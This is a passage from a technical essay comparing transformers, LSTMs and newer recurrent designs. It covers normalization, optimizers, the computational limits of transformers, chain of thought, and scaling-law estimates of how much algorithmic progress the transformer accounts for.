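Normalization corrects the scale of the numbers inside a network. Layer normalization, the kind in the original transformer, subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides each difference by the entries' standard deviation. For example, both (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Learned weights can then rescale the result.

Without this step, the scale can shrink or grow exponentially with depth. Ji and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, each layer without a shortcut multiplies the variance of the numbers by some c below 1, while each layer with a shortcut multiplies it by 1 + c. If c is 0.5, 24 layers multiply the variance by about 0.00000006 without shortcuts and about 17,000 with them.

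Normalization inside the branch F also makes shortcuts work better. It gives each branch's output about the same variance, while the variance of the running total x keeps growing, so the fiftieth branch contributes only about a fiftieth of the total. Martens and colleagues trace this explanation to earlier work by De and Smith. Because later branches contribute so little, a deep network starts out close to passing its input through unchanged, and training can add complexity gradually.

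Normalization can also be replaced. In 2023, He and colleagues trained a transformer with their modified attention, weighted shortcuts and no normalization. After 50,000 updates on web text, its perplexity was 24.7, the same as the standard transformer's.

### Adam and plain gradient descent

An optimizer is part of the training procedure rather than the architecture, but changing either can make a deep network trainable, as the experiments with K-FAC show. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides that change by a running estimate of the usual size of the weight's gradients. If one weight has a steady gradient of 100 and another has 0.01, SGD changes the first weight 10,000 times as much as the second, while Adam changes both by about the same amount.

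Researchers had reported that transformer language models could not be trained with SGD. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for conditions in which SGD works. They added momentum (an average of recent gradients) to SGD, limited the gradient's length, and tuned the settings of both optimizers. They then varied the batch size, which is the number of text sequences used for each update. Every run in the table trained the same 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens.

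| Batch size | Updates (approximate) | SGD perplexity | Adam perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40,000 | 30.76 | 28.77 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 33.08 | 28.20 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 65.94 | 29.36 |

SGD's perplexity was only 7% higher than Adam's at a batch size of 64, but more than twice Adam's at 1,024. With smaller batches and long training, SGD beat Adam on models with 410 million parameters (batch size 8) and 1 billion parameters (batch size 16).

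So SGD can train a transformer, but it makes poor use of large batches. Labs need large batches to keep many chips busy at once, while SGD needs many small updates in sequence. Adam's advantage here resembles the transformer's over the LSTM, since both let a lab use more hardware at once. But Srećković and colleagues tested nothing near the size of a leading model, so their result doesn't show that SGD would be practical at that scale.

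### When a training fix counts as new power

The evidence on depth favors the view that architectures only remove constraints. For the deep networks built without shortcuts in 2015, better weights existed than training could find, and researchers later trained similar networks without adding shortcuts. But these needed more updates or a more compute-intensive optimizer than networks with shortcuts, and were sometimes slightly less accurate. Shortcuts explain little of the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks, because recurrent layers can have them too.

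In 2015, however, there was a good case that residual connections added power. Training a plain network for three times as long hadn't helped, and nobody knew another way to make a network of that kind benefit from so many layers. Residual connections therefore let people build networks they couldn't otherwise have built with any realistic resources.

The later work shows that this judgment depends on when it is made. Before 2023, one couldn't give a compute-equivalent gain for the shortcuts in a deep transformer, because the version without them got stuck at a high loss. After the change to attention, the gain was about 5 at the scale He and colleagues tested, assuming that an update takes about the same compute in both versions. The shortcuts were the same as before, but people could now train the version without them better.

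In 2015, shortcuts gave engineers what could fairly be called new power, but it was never established that the plain architecture itself lacked that power. For the fixed-size state, there is a proof that no training method can get around the limit on copying. There was no such proof for deep plain networks, and the copying argument of 2015 already suggested that the problem was in how they were trained.

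## Step-by-step computation, where transformers are weaker

An LSTM can do some tasks that a transformer, as far as anyone can tell, cannot. In these tasks, each step depends on the result of the step before.

A transformer with 32 layers puts every token through 32 layers, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. At each layer, a token can read from all the earlier tokens, but only what the layer below computed for them. The answer at the last token therefore depends on a chain of 32 successive layers. In a recurrent network, each token adds another step, so even a single layer goes through ten thousand successive updates on a text of ten thousand tokens. This long chain of updates also makes the network slow to train.

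### Parity and swaps

The simplest example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A recurrent network needs only a state with two values, which it switches at each 1 and leaves unchanged at each 0. When the string ends, the state gives the answer, however long the string was.

A transformer needs another method, such as an attention head that gives every position equal weight, so that its output is the share of ones in the string. Later layers would then have to compute from this share whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping one bit always reverses the answer, but it changes the share by only 0.01 in a string of 100 bits and by 0.0001 in a string of 10,000 bits.

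Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that this problem is general. With ordinary softmax attention, changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the model's predictions for parity approach guessing on long strings. The result is stronger for hard attention, where only the best match counts. For any such transformer, one can fix a small share of the input symbols so that they capture its attention, and the output then depends on only a limited number of the others. Flipping an ignored bit changes the parity but not the output.

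Hahn's proof for softmax attention assumes that a small difference in one layer stays small in the next. Layer normalization can break this assumption because it divides by the standard deviation, which turns the vector (0.0001, −0.0001) into (1, −1). *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a transformer that recognizes parity with perfect accuracy, and uses layer normalization to bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. So weights that solve parity exist, but they are hard to find by training. In Danieli and colleagues' tests, a trained transformer layer did little better than chance on strings of 100 bits.

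Parity also has a shortcut, because the order of the bits doesn't matter. Tracking a series of swaps is harder. Suppose five cups are in a row, with a ball under the first. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5, moves the ball to position 5. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 3, so counting the swaps doesn't help. A recurrent network can store the ball's position and update it at each swap.

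Tasks like this can occur in ordinary text. A program may swap the values of its variables many times before using one, and the characters in a story may trade objects. Another example is following a chess game from a list that gives only each move's starting and ending squares.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. The class is defined using circuits made of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least some fixed number of its inputs are 1. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. Like transformers, these circuits can be very wide but not deep.

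The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows with the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to identify any position in the text, which takes 11 bits for 2,048 tokens and 20 bits for a million. Real models use a fixed precision, which is more restrictive once inputs are long enough. Higher precision wouldn't remove the limit either, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical. The earlier proofs that transformers are Turing complete don't conflict with this, because they let the model write intermediate steps, while Merrill and Sabharwal's proof covers a model that has to answer right away.

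Parity is in TC⁰, but tracking swaps of five objects probably isn't. Tracking swaps is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and whose circuits may get deeper as the logarithm of the input length grows. If TC⁰ circuits, which have fixed depth, could track the swaps, they could solve every problem in NC¹, so the two classes would be the same. Complexity theorists widely believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The case against the transformer here is therefore a little weaker than the case against the fixed-size state in copying, which can be proved by simple counting.

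The limit may also matter only for very long inputs. Combining swaps in pairs, as a parallel scan does with the steps of a linear recurrence, reduces 1,024 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. If a transformer needed two or three layers for each round, a model with 32 layers could in principle handle that many swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their result applies to sufficiently long inputs and doesn't rule out transformers solving hard problems on short ones. Hahn makes the same point and adds that people rarely nest sentences deeply, so natural language may seldom require the abilities transformers lack.

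### State-space models have the same limit

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the state-space model Mamba and its predecessor S4 are also limited to TC⁰. They therefore face the same obstacle to tracking swaps as transformers, even though they update a state once per token.

Their updates are too simple. In Mamba's recurrent layer, each token multiplies every slot of the state by some number and then adds something. A product of numbers is the same in any order, and a shallow circuit can compute the product of a thousand of them directly, without taking a thousand sequential steps. A swap mixes two slots, and the order of swaps matters. To represent swaps, the update has to multiply the state by a full matrix that depends on the token, or apply a nonlinear function at every step, as an LSTM does.

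Merrill and colleagues tested this by training models on three sets of 60 operations. The first set was addition modulo 60, which works like adding minutes on a clock, so order doesn't matter. In the second, order matters but the problem is still in TC⁰. The third was the 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps, and combining these is as hard as any problem in NC¹. After every operation in a sequence, the model had to give the combined result so far. Merrill and colleagues then looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy at each sequence length.

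A one-layer recurrent network learned all three tasks at every length, as did a modified state-space model whose matrix depends on the token. In the two tasks where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, and the transformer usually needed at least as many as Mamba. The theorem predicts this growth for the third task but not for the second, so the transformers either can't express the solution to the second task or can't find it in training.

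The best-known tests of this kind are in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), by Delétang and colleagues. They grouped tasks by the type of machine that can solve them, trained several architectures on short strings, and tested them on much longer ones. On parity, recurrent networks and LSTMs generalized to the longer strings, while transformers did about as well as guessing. But recurrent networks needed an added memory, such as a stack, for tasks like reversing a string.

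### The cost of dropping recurrence

An LSTM can imitate any machine with a fixed number of states, so it can track parity or swaps through a text of any length. Vaswani and colleagues gave up this ability when they removed recurrence in 2017. In return, the transformer could train on all positions at once and read directly from earlier text. Patel's suggestion that architectural advances remove artificial hindrances is therefore incomplete, because this advance also introduced a restriction.

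Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer has similar limits, which they call the "parallelism tradeoff". They also mention that the limits might help by narrowing down what the model has to learn, though they have no evidence for this.

A model can train quickly without giving up as much step-by-step computation as the transformer does. A parallel scan also works when the update is a full matrix, so a linear recurrent network can track swaps and still train quickly. Danieli and colleagues' parallel method works even with a nonlinear update, although they tested their simplified networks on parity rather than swaps. But these methods became practical for language models only years after the transformer.

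### Writing out the steps

A transformer can get around its fixed depth by writing a chain of thought. Suppose the ball starts under cup 1, and the swaps are 1 and 3, 3 and 5, and 2 and 5. The model writes "3", then "5", then "2". For each step, it only has to look up the last position it wrote and the next swap in the list. Every new token goes through all the layers again and can build on the results of earlier passes. A thousand written steps in a 32-layer model can therefore form a chain of 32,000 layers.

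Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The answer depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including swaps |
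| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time |

The last class, P, includes solving systems of linear equations and most other problems that computer scientists consider tractable. The third row requires a slight change to how the model normalizes its vectors. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a number of steps proportional to n is also enough to compute every linear-time function, if attention spreads its weight evenly over the best matches. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related finite-precision result by Li and colleagues, in which chain of thought lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers.

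Chain of thought clearly removes a restriction, because the model can keep the same architecture and weights and is only newly allowed to write before answering. If the conjectures about these classes are right, it also adds power in the strictest sense, because it enlarges the set of problems the model can solve. The two views therefore describe the same change here and don't disagree about any fact.

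Chain of thought also suits the way transformers train, because the model can learn all the steps in parallel if the training text already contains them. Recurrent networks benefit less from writing out steps. Wen and colleagues proved that written steps can't recover text that a fixed-size state has lost, whereas a transformer can write out the sequential work that it can't do in one pass. Chain of thought therefore remedies the transformer's main weakness without changing the architecture, though it makes answers slower.

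Many models now learn to write better chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this adds new reasoning ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared trained models with their base models, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded. A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. With enough attempts, the base models caught up and solved some problems that the trained models no longer could. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths were all present in the base models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests an explanation, which is that standard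 training reinforces successful attempts, so a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. The paper proposes a curriculum to overcome this limit. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) argues that much longer training can also overcome it, and reports successes on problems where the base model failed in every attempt. Allowing many attempts can also overstate a base model's ability if the answers are short, because some of its successes may be lucky guesses.

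### Looped transformers

Other researchers have put more sequential steps into the network itself. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same group of layers several times. *LoopCD* (2026) describes one such model, Huginn-0125, which has two layers at the start, four in the loop and two at the end. With 32 passes through the loop, it applies 132 layers in sequence but stores weights for only eight. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2019. A related approach, which resembles chain of thought without the words, feeds vectors back into the model as extra positions in the sequence. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes this from looping because the added computation takes place in the context.

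A loop with a fixed number of passes is still a network of fixed depth, so the TC⁰ limit applies to Huginn with 32 passes. A looped model can exceed the limit only if the number of passes grows with the input. With the method of combining pairs, a few extra passes would be enough each time the list of swaps doubled in length.

The results so far are mixed. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that Fan and colleagues got looped transformers to handle longer inputs than usual on parity and binary addition, assuming the right number of passes was known. In larger experiments with 250 billion tokens, Saunshi and colleagues found that looped models had a stronger bias toward reasoning than ordinary transformers of the same effective depth, but were worse at memorizing facts and predicting text. This makes sense if facts need many separate weights and reasoning needs many steps. *Looped World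 Models* (2026) cites other work in which looped models matched standard ones at in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) with less than 10% of the parameters.

Models also usually have to be trained with looping. Simply repeating layers in a finished model gives the later layers vectors unlike those they were trained on. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that this lowers accuracy by several percentage points, but presents a method that avoids the drop.

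### Linear recurrences that can track state

Another solution is to give a linear recurrence a richer update. For parity, a single negative number is enough. A slot starts at 1, and each 1 in the input multiplies it by −1. After the string 0011, the slot is back at 1, which means the number of 1s is even. Mamba can't do this, because it multiplies its slots only by numbers between 0 and 1. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) reports that Grazzi and colleagues proved that no finite-precision linear recurrence can solve parity if all its factors (strictly, the eigenvalues of its update matrices) are positive.

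Swaps need a matrix. DeltaNet is a linear recurrence that multiplies its state by

I − βkkᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a key of length 1, and β is a number computed from the token. Take k = (1, −1)/√2 and a state that holds the values 5 and 3. With β = 1, the result is (4, 4), so the network has averaged the two values and lost track of which was which. With β = 2, it is (3, 5), a perfect swap. The original DeltaNet kept β below 1. Extending its range to 2 gives the matrix a negative factor and costs almost nothing.

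In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) combined attention with Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet in which old contents can also fade. They first tested small models on short pieces of code. In one task, the code swapped the values of variables, and the model had to give the final value of one of them. In another, the model had to look up an entry in a list of bits. In the third, it had to track a variable and then use its value to find the right entry. The table gives the results for the hardest version of each task. Guessing would score 20% in the first column and 50% in the others.

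| Model | Tracking | Lookup | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | falls quickly with length | near perfect | falls with length |
| Gated DeltaNet alone | near perfect | 68% | falls with length |
| Hybrid | near perfect | perfect | near perfect |
| Hybrid without negative factors | 36% | perfect | 57% |

Merrill and colleagues also proved, under the usual conjecture, that neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can solve the combined task at every length, while a hybrid can. This is the clearest case of an architecture adding power. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) found that DeltaNet with negative factors learned to track variables in transcripts of Python sessions even when the transcripts seldom revealed their values, while transformers failed even when the values were revealed often. However, when the changes were partly random, linear recurrences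 had trouble because exact tracking required rescaling a set of probabilities at every step, which is a nonlinear operation.

Merrill and colleagues then trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters and compared it with Olmo 3, a similarly sized transformer. In the hybrid, Gated DeltaNet replaced the three-quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers that could read only a limited stretch of recent text. The hybrid reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on MMLU exam questions with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer scored 70.9 when both used the same method to extend their context.

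It is less clear that the ability to track state caused these gains. The theory is about tasks like running code, but after the main training phase the hybrid scored 17.1 on code and the transformer 19.6. Further training on selected data put the hybrid slightly ahead, at 32.9 to 32.1. More awkwardly, removing the negative factors barely changed how the loss fell with scale, although it had ruined performance on the tracking task. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. Gated DeltaNet may help for another reason, such as more stable training, or it may have an advantage over transformers even without negative factors.

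Their theory does suggest how limits on what a model can compute might affect ordinary language modeling. A model that can't represent a rule can still memorize common cases. With five cups there are ten possible swaps, so a large model could memorize all 1,000 lists of three swaps, but there are 10 billion lists of ten. Memorizing takes more examples than learning the rule, and perhaps more parameters. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, the data fit best if tasks that the transformer can't express require more training tokens but reach the same final loss. If so, a difference in expressive power would appear in the average loss as a need for more data, which is what the constraint view predicts.

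## How the transformer's advantage changes with training compute

Researchers can check Amodei's claim about slopes by training both architectures at many sizes. If the slopes differ, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain in small models is a poor guide to its gain in large ones until researchers work out how the gain grows with training compute.

### From two exponents to a gain

Suppose an old and a new architecture approach the same irreducible loss E, along the curves

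L = E + a·C^(−α) (old)

L = E + b·C^(−β) (new)

An old model with compute C′ matches a new model with compute C when a·C′^(−α) = b·C^(−β). Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the gain:

C′/C = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

The first factor is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows as a power of compute. That power depends on the ratio of the exponents, so when the exponents are below 0.1, a gap of a few hundredths between them matters a great deal.

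Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to a one-layer LSTM (a = 39.7, α = 0.067) and to a modern transformer (b = 86.2, β = 0.093). The ratio of the exponents is 1.388, so the gain grows as C^0.388, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. They also fitted an early transformer, built from parts that were standard in 2017 (b = 74.9, β = 0.089). Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

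| Transformer's compute (operations) | Gain of the modern transformer over the LSTM | Gain of the early transformer over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15 | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 91 | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 540 | 280 |
| 10²² | 3,200 | 1,300 |

Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments. The two transformers are almost equal there, but at 10²² operations one's gain is 2.5 times the other's, because their exponents differ by 0.004 and their coefficients differ slightly.

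The gain also depends on which model's compute is fixed. If the LSTM has the budget of 10²² operations instead of the transformer, the modern transformer's gain is about 340, because an LSTM with that budget reaches only a loss at which the two designs are still fairly close. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain using the old method's budget, but their totals for 2023 match their fitted curves only if the transformer's budget is used.

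The next table shows how the result changes when only the LSTM's exponent varies and its loss at 10¹⁶ operations stays at the fitted value.

| LSTM exponent | Gap to the modern transformer | LSTM loss at 10¹⁷ | Gain at 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.072 | 0.021 | 4.75 | 710 |
| 0.068 | 0.025 | 4.78 | 2,400 |
| 0.067 | 0.026 | 4.78 | 3,200 |
| 0.066 | 0.027 | 4.79 | 4,500 |
| 0.062 | 0.031 | 4.82 | 19,000 |

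A shift of 0.001, the margin of error that Gundlach and colleagues report for the LSTM, changes the gain by about 40%. A shift of 0.005 changes the gain by a factor of about five, but changes the loss at 10¹⁷ by only about 0.03. Slightly better tuning of the largest LSTMs could easily change the loss by that much.

### The experiments behind the exponents

The models were very small, with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 million to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. All of them trained on ordinary web text. For each architecture, Gundlach and colleagues did short trial runs with eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, and used the results to set the learning rate for every model size. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

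They followed the best practice for LSTMs from before the transformer, except that they left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing a small dataset. With plenty of web text, dropout only did harm, and removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They used one layer because a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size and improved more slowly with scale.

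The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew within the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues put the irreducible loss at 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above that level, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as slightly larger than two earlier estimates, 60 by Ho and colleagues (2024) and 20 to 50 by Sanderson and colleagues (2025). But the estimate by Sanderson and colleagues was for about 10¹⁹ operations, where the fitted curves give 130 to 220, so the results agree less closely than they seem to.

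The refinements made to the transformer since 2017 had no comparable effect. Gundlach and colleagues built the early transformer by reverting the modern one's activation function (the simple nonlinear function in each layer), normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule. The two versions had scaling exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, which they treat as nearly identical. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent also left the slope about the same. The switch to the transformer therefore seems to have changed the slope, while later improvements mostly shifted the scaling line without changing its slope.

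### The 22,000-fold gain

These experiments were meant to explain a much larger estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), who analyzed hundreds of published language models. They estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000. That is 2.83 times a year, or a doubling of efficiency every eight months.

Gundlach and colleagues found no gain that large at small scale. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain at the scale of a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ operations. Even with generous estimates from other work for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, the total stayed under 100-fold.

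At 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of the compute frontier in 2023, they recover much more:

| Change | Extrapolated gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, scaled by the advice of 2020 | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. The second row reflects a change in how labs divided compute between model size and training data, not a change in architecture. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended that labs put most of any extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so labs that followed the earlier advice had wasted a growing share of their compute as they scaled up. Multiplying the first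 two rows shows that the LSTM is about 1,300 times less efficient than the early transformer at this budget when both are scaled well.

The total leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers, an error in the exponents, or many small innovations that they didn't test could explain the gap.

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, put the total at 6,930. Most commentary still quotes that version, and Gundlach and colleagues' abstract on the 2026 ICML conference site gives the same total. The revision halved the total but left the share due to scale-dependent improvements at close to 90%, which suggests that the share is the more reliable result.

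The 22,000 figure is itself in doubt, so coming close to it would not prove the method right. A researcher who helped produce the estimate explains in Epoch AI's newsletter that it was based on the assumption that software quality depends only on the date and is the same at every lab. If labs with more compute also have better algorithms, the analysis can attribute progress to the wrong factor. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. That would leave about 2,200, which is less than Gundlach and colleagues recover.

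### Why gains don't multiply neatly

Estimates of this kind often multiply the gains from separate improvements. Gundlach and colleagues measured several of these gains by removing one part at a time from a small modern transformer. The model needed 87% more compute with normalization after each step instead of before it, 44% more with the older position encoding, and 17% more with the older activation function. The learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

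Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as the early one, but the measured factor was 1.33. For the change from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9.

This happens when parts depend on each other. Suppose two parts help only in combination, and together they halve the compute a model needs. Removing either one doubles the compute needed, so each appears to save a factor of 2, and multiplying the two gives 4. But removing both also only doubles the compute, because the two parts share a single benefit. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in a Model T.

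The size of the shortfall is uncertain, however. The factors of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many sizes. Individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 isn't far below the predicted 3.55. So for the refinements since 2017, the choice of method matters about as much as the interaction does.

### Progress measured against a moving gap

Scale-dependent improvements also make it hard to say how fast algorithms are progressing. If the compute of leading models grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the early transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of 4.1^0.328, or about 1.59, a year. Efficiency measured against the LSTM would therefore appear to rise 59% a year even if nobody invented anything after 2017. Measured against another transformer with the same exponent, the same models would show no progress.

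This is why Gundlach and colleagues could get annual growth of either 63% or zero for the same series of models, depending on the reference they chose, and both numbers are correct. A small lab that trained with 10¹⁶ operations throughout would have gained a factor of only about 20 from all these algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with hardware, which improved about 32-fold over ten years under Moore's law.

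Because the transformer's advantage grows with training compute, the 352 figure combines the effect of inventing the transformer with that of the growth in compute that made it so valuable. There is no neutral way to divide the credit between them. At the scale of the first experiments, a researcher would have found the transformer a useful but unremarkable improvement.

### How far to trust the slope

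Epoch AI's post calls the step from these experiments to 10²³ operations "heroically extrapolating". By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ operations. The fits use only points from 10¹⁶ upward, so the LSTM's exponent is based on roughly one power of ten, and the 2023 figure extends it over five more. Even the factor of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation, since the LSTM's fitted curve reaches that loss only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

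Slopes measured on small models have been wrong before. Gundlach and colleagues note that the 2020 advice on model size failed partly because it came from small models and left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Those parameters could distort the slope here too. The largest LSTM has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, so its vocabulary table has 19.3 million parameters, or 94% of the total. The largest transformer has more than half of its parameters in its layers. Most of the compute added by widening the LSTM therefore went to the table that turns its output into probabilities. In a much wider LSTM, the recurrent part would use most of the compute, and nobody has measured whether the slope would stay the same.

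Part of the difference in slope may also come from depth, because the transformers got deeper as they got wider while the LSTM kept its single layer. Recurrent networks can also be deep if they use residual connections. The LSTM's training signal went back only 32 tokens at a time, although the texts were 128 tokens long. However, texts that short avoid most of the LSTM's trouble with distant context, so longer ones would probably have widened the gap.

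Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong exponent by changing the gap by 25% in each direction. When they kept the LSTM's measured loss at 10¹⁶ fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the total in every case. So the experiments are decent evidence that the gain grows, but they provide only a poor estimate of its size.

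The architectures may not all have the same irreducible loss. Refitting the curves with values from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the totals little, but each refit used the same value for all the architectures. Suppose the LSTM had the transformer's exponent, 0.093, but a higher irreducible loss of 2.77. Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ operations, its curve would differ from the published one by less than 0.004. Yet no amount of compute would bring its loss down to 2.68, the predicted loss of a modern transformer trained with 10²² operations. This limit would be worse for the LSTM than a shallow slope. The separate fits for each family don't rule it out, because Gundlach and colleagues capped the irreducible loss at 2.2, and their data can't rule it out either.

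### Other measurements of the exponent

The earliest large study suggested the opposite. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained models for translation, language, images and speech on increasing amounts of data. Better architectures lowered the error but didn't change the exponent that describes how error falls as data increases. For word-level language models, two kinds of recurrent network with very different internal structures both had exponents within 1% of 0.0656. A four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% less accurate than a two-layer one but had the same exponent.

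The study's language models were all recurrent, however, so it doesn't show how the transformer compares. One of the speech models used attention, but it still processed the audio with LSTM layers. The exponents also describe how error falls with data, and two architectures can learn equally well from extra data while needing different amounts of compute.

The shape of the fitted curve also matters. Hestness and colleagues used a plain power law, with no irreducible loss, for their language models. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) calls this the simplest of the curve forms in common use. On a plain logarithmic plot, the curves of Gundlach and colleagues would have slopes of about 0.040 and 0.051 at 10¹⁷ operations, so a gap of 0.026 would appear to be about 0.010.

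In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models with about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One model was a transformer throughout, and another used an LSTM for the half that writes the translation. When the amount of data was the main limit, the loss of both models fell roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the data. A design with a 5% higher loss therefore needs 1.05⁴, or about 1.22, times as much data to reach the same loss, however low that target is.

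This result closely fits the constraint view, since the worse architecture needed only a constant factor more data to match the better one. But the hybrid still used a transformer to read the source sentence, so it included the component whose value is in question. Bansal and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for very different architectures.

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared LSTMs with transformers trained on 23,000 hours of recordings to predict the next moments of speech. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the transformer improved faster with compute. The reducible part of the loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Halving this part of the loss therefore took 63.5 times as much compute with the LSTM and 33.7 times as much with the transformer.

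This supports Gundlach and colleagues on two points that their experiments left open. The LSTMs had several layers with residual connections and normalization, so a lack of depth can't explain the whole difference in slope. The same irreducible loss, 0.306, also fitted both architectures. But the transformer's gain grew only as C^0.18, where C is training compute. That is about 1.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2.4-fold in text. Such short stretches of speech may contain less information that attention can use.

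For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models at Google, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The models included designs that weaken or replace attention, but no LSTM. The table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to performance on held-out text against compute. These slopes use different units from the exponents above, so only their rankings can be compared.

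| Architecture | Main difference from the standard transformer | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 0.54 |
| GLU-Transformer | different feed-forward layer | 0.49 |
| MoS-Transformer | different output layer | 0.43 |
| Lightweight convolution | convolution in place of attention | 0.32 |
| MLP-Mixer | fixed mixing of positions in the input | 0.32 |
| Performer | linear attention | 0.25 |

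In this table, the designs that kept the original attention generally scaled much like the standard transformer, and those that replaced it scaled worse. But the two lowest slopes in the study belonged to designs with ordinary attention: ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer (0.08), and the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model (0.23). Tay and colleagues caution that they scaled the largest Switch model poorly. Some designs were competitive only at small sizes. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had designed, slightly beat the standard transformer at the smallest size but fell behind at the largest. However, every model trained for the same number of steps regardless of size, so few of them made the best use of their compute, and the slopes partly reflect how well each design suited that schedule.

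The results of these studies conflict less than their conclusions do. Hestness and colleagues compared recurrent networks mainly with each other, and Bansal and colleagues kept attention in every model. The exponent changed in the studies that removed attention or replaced it with something that needs less compute. This evidence suggests that any purely recurrent model would fall further behind transformers as it grows.

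### A recurrent family that keeps up

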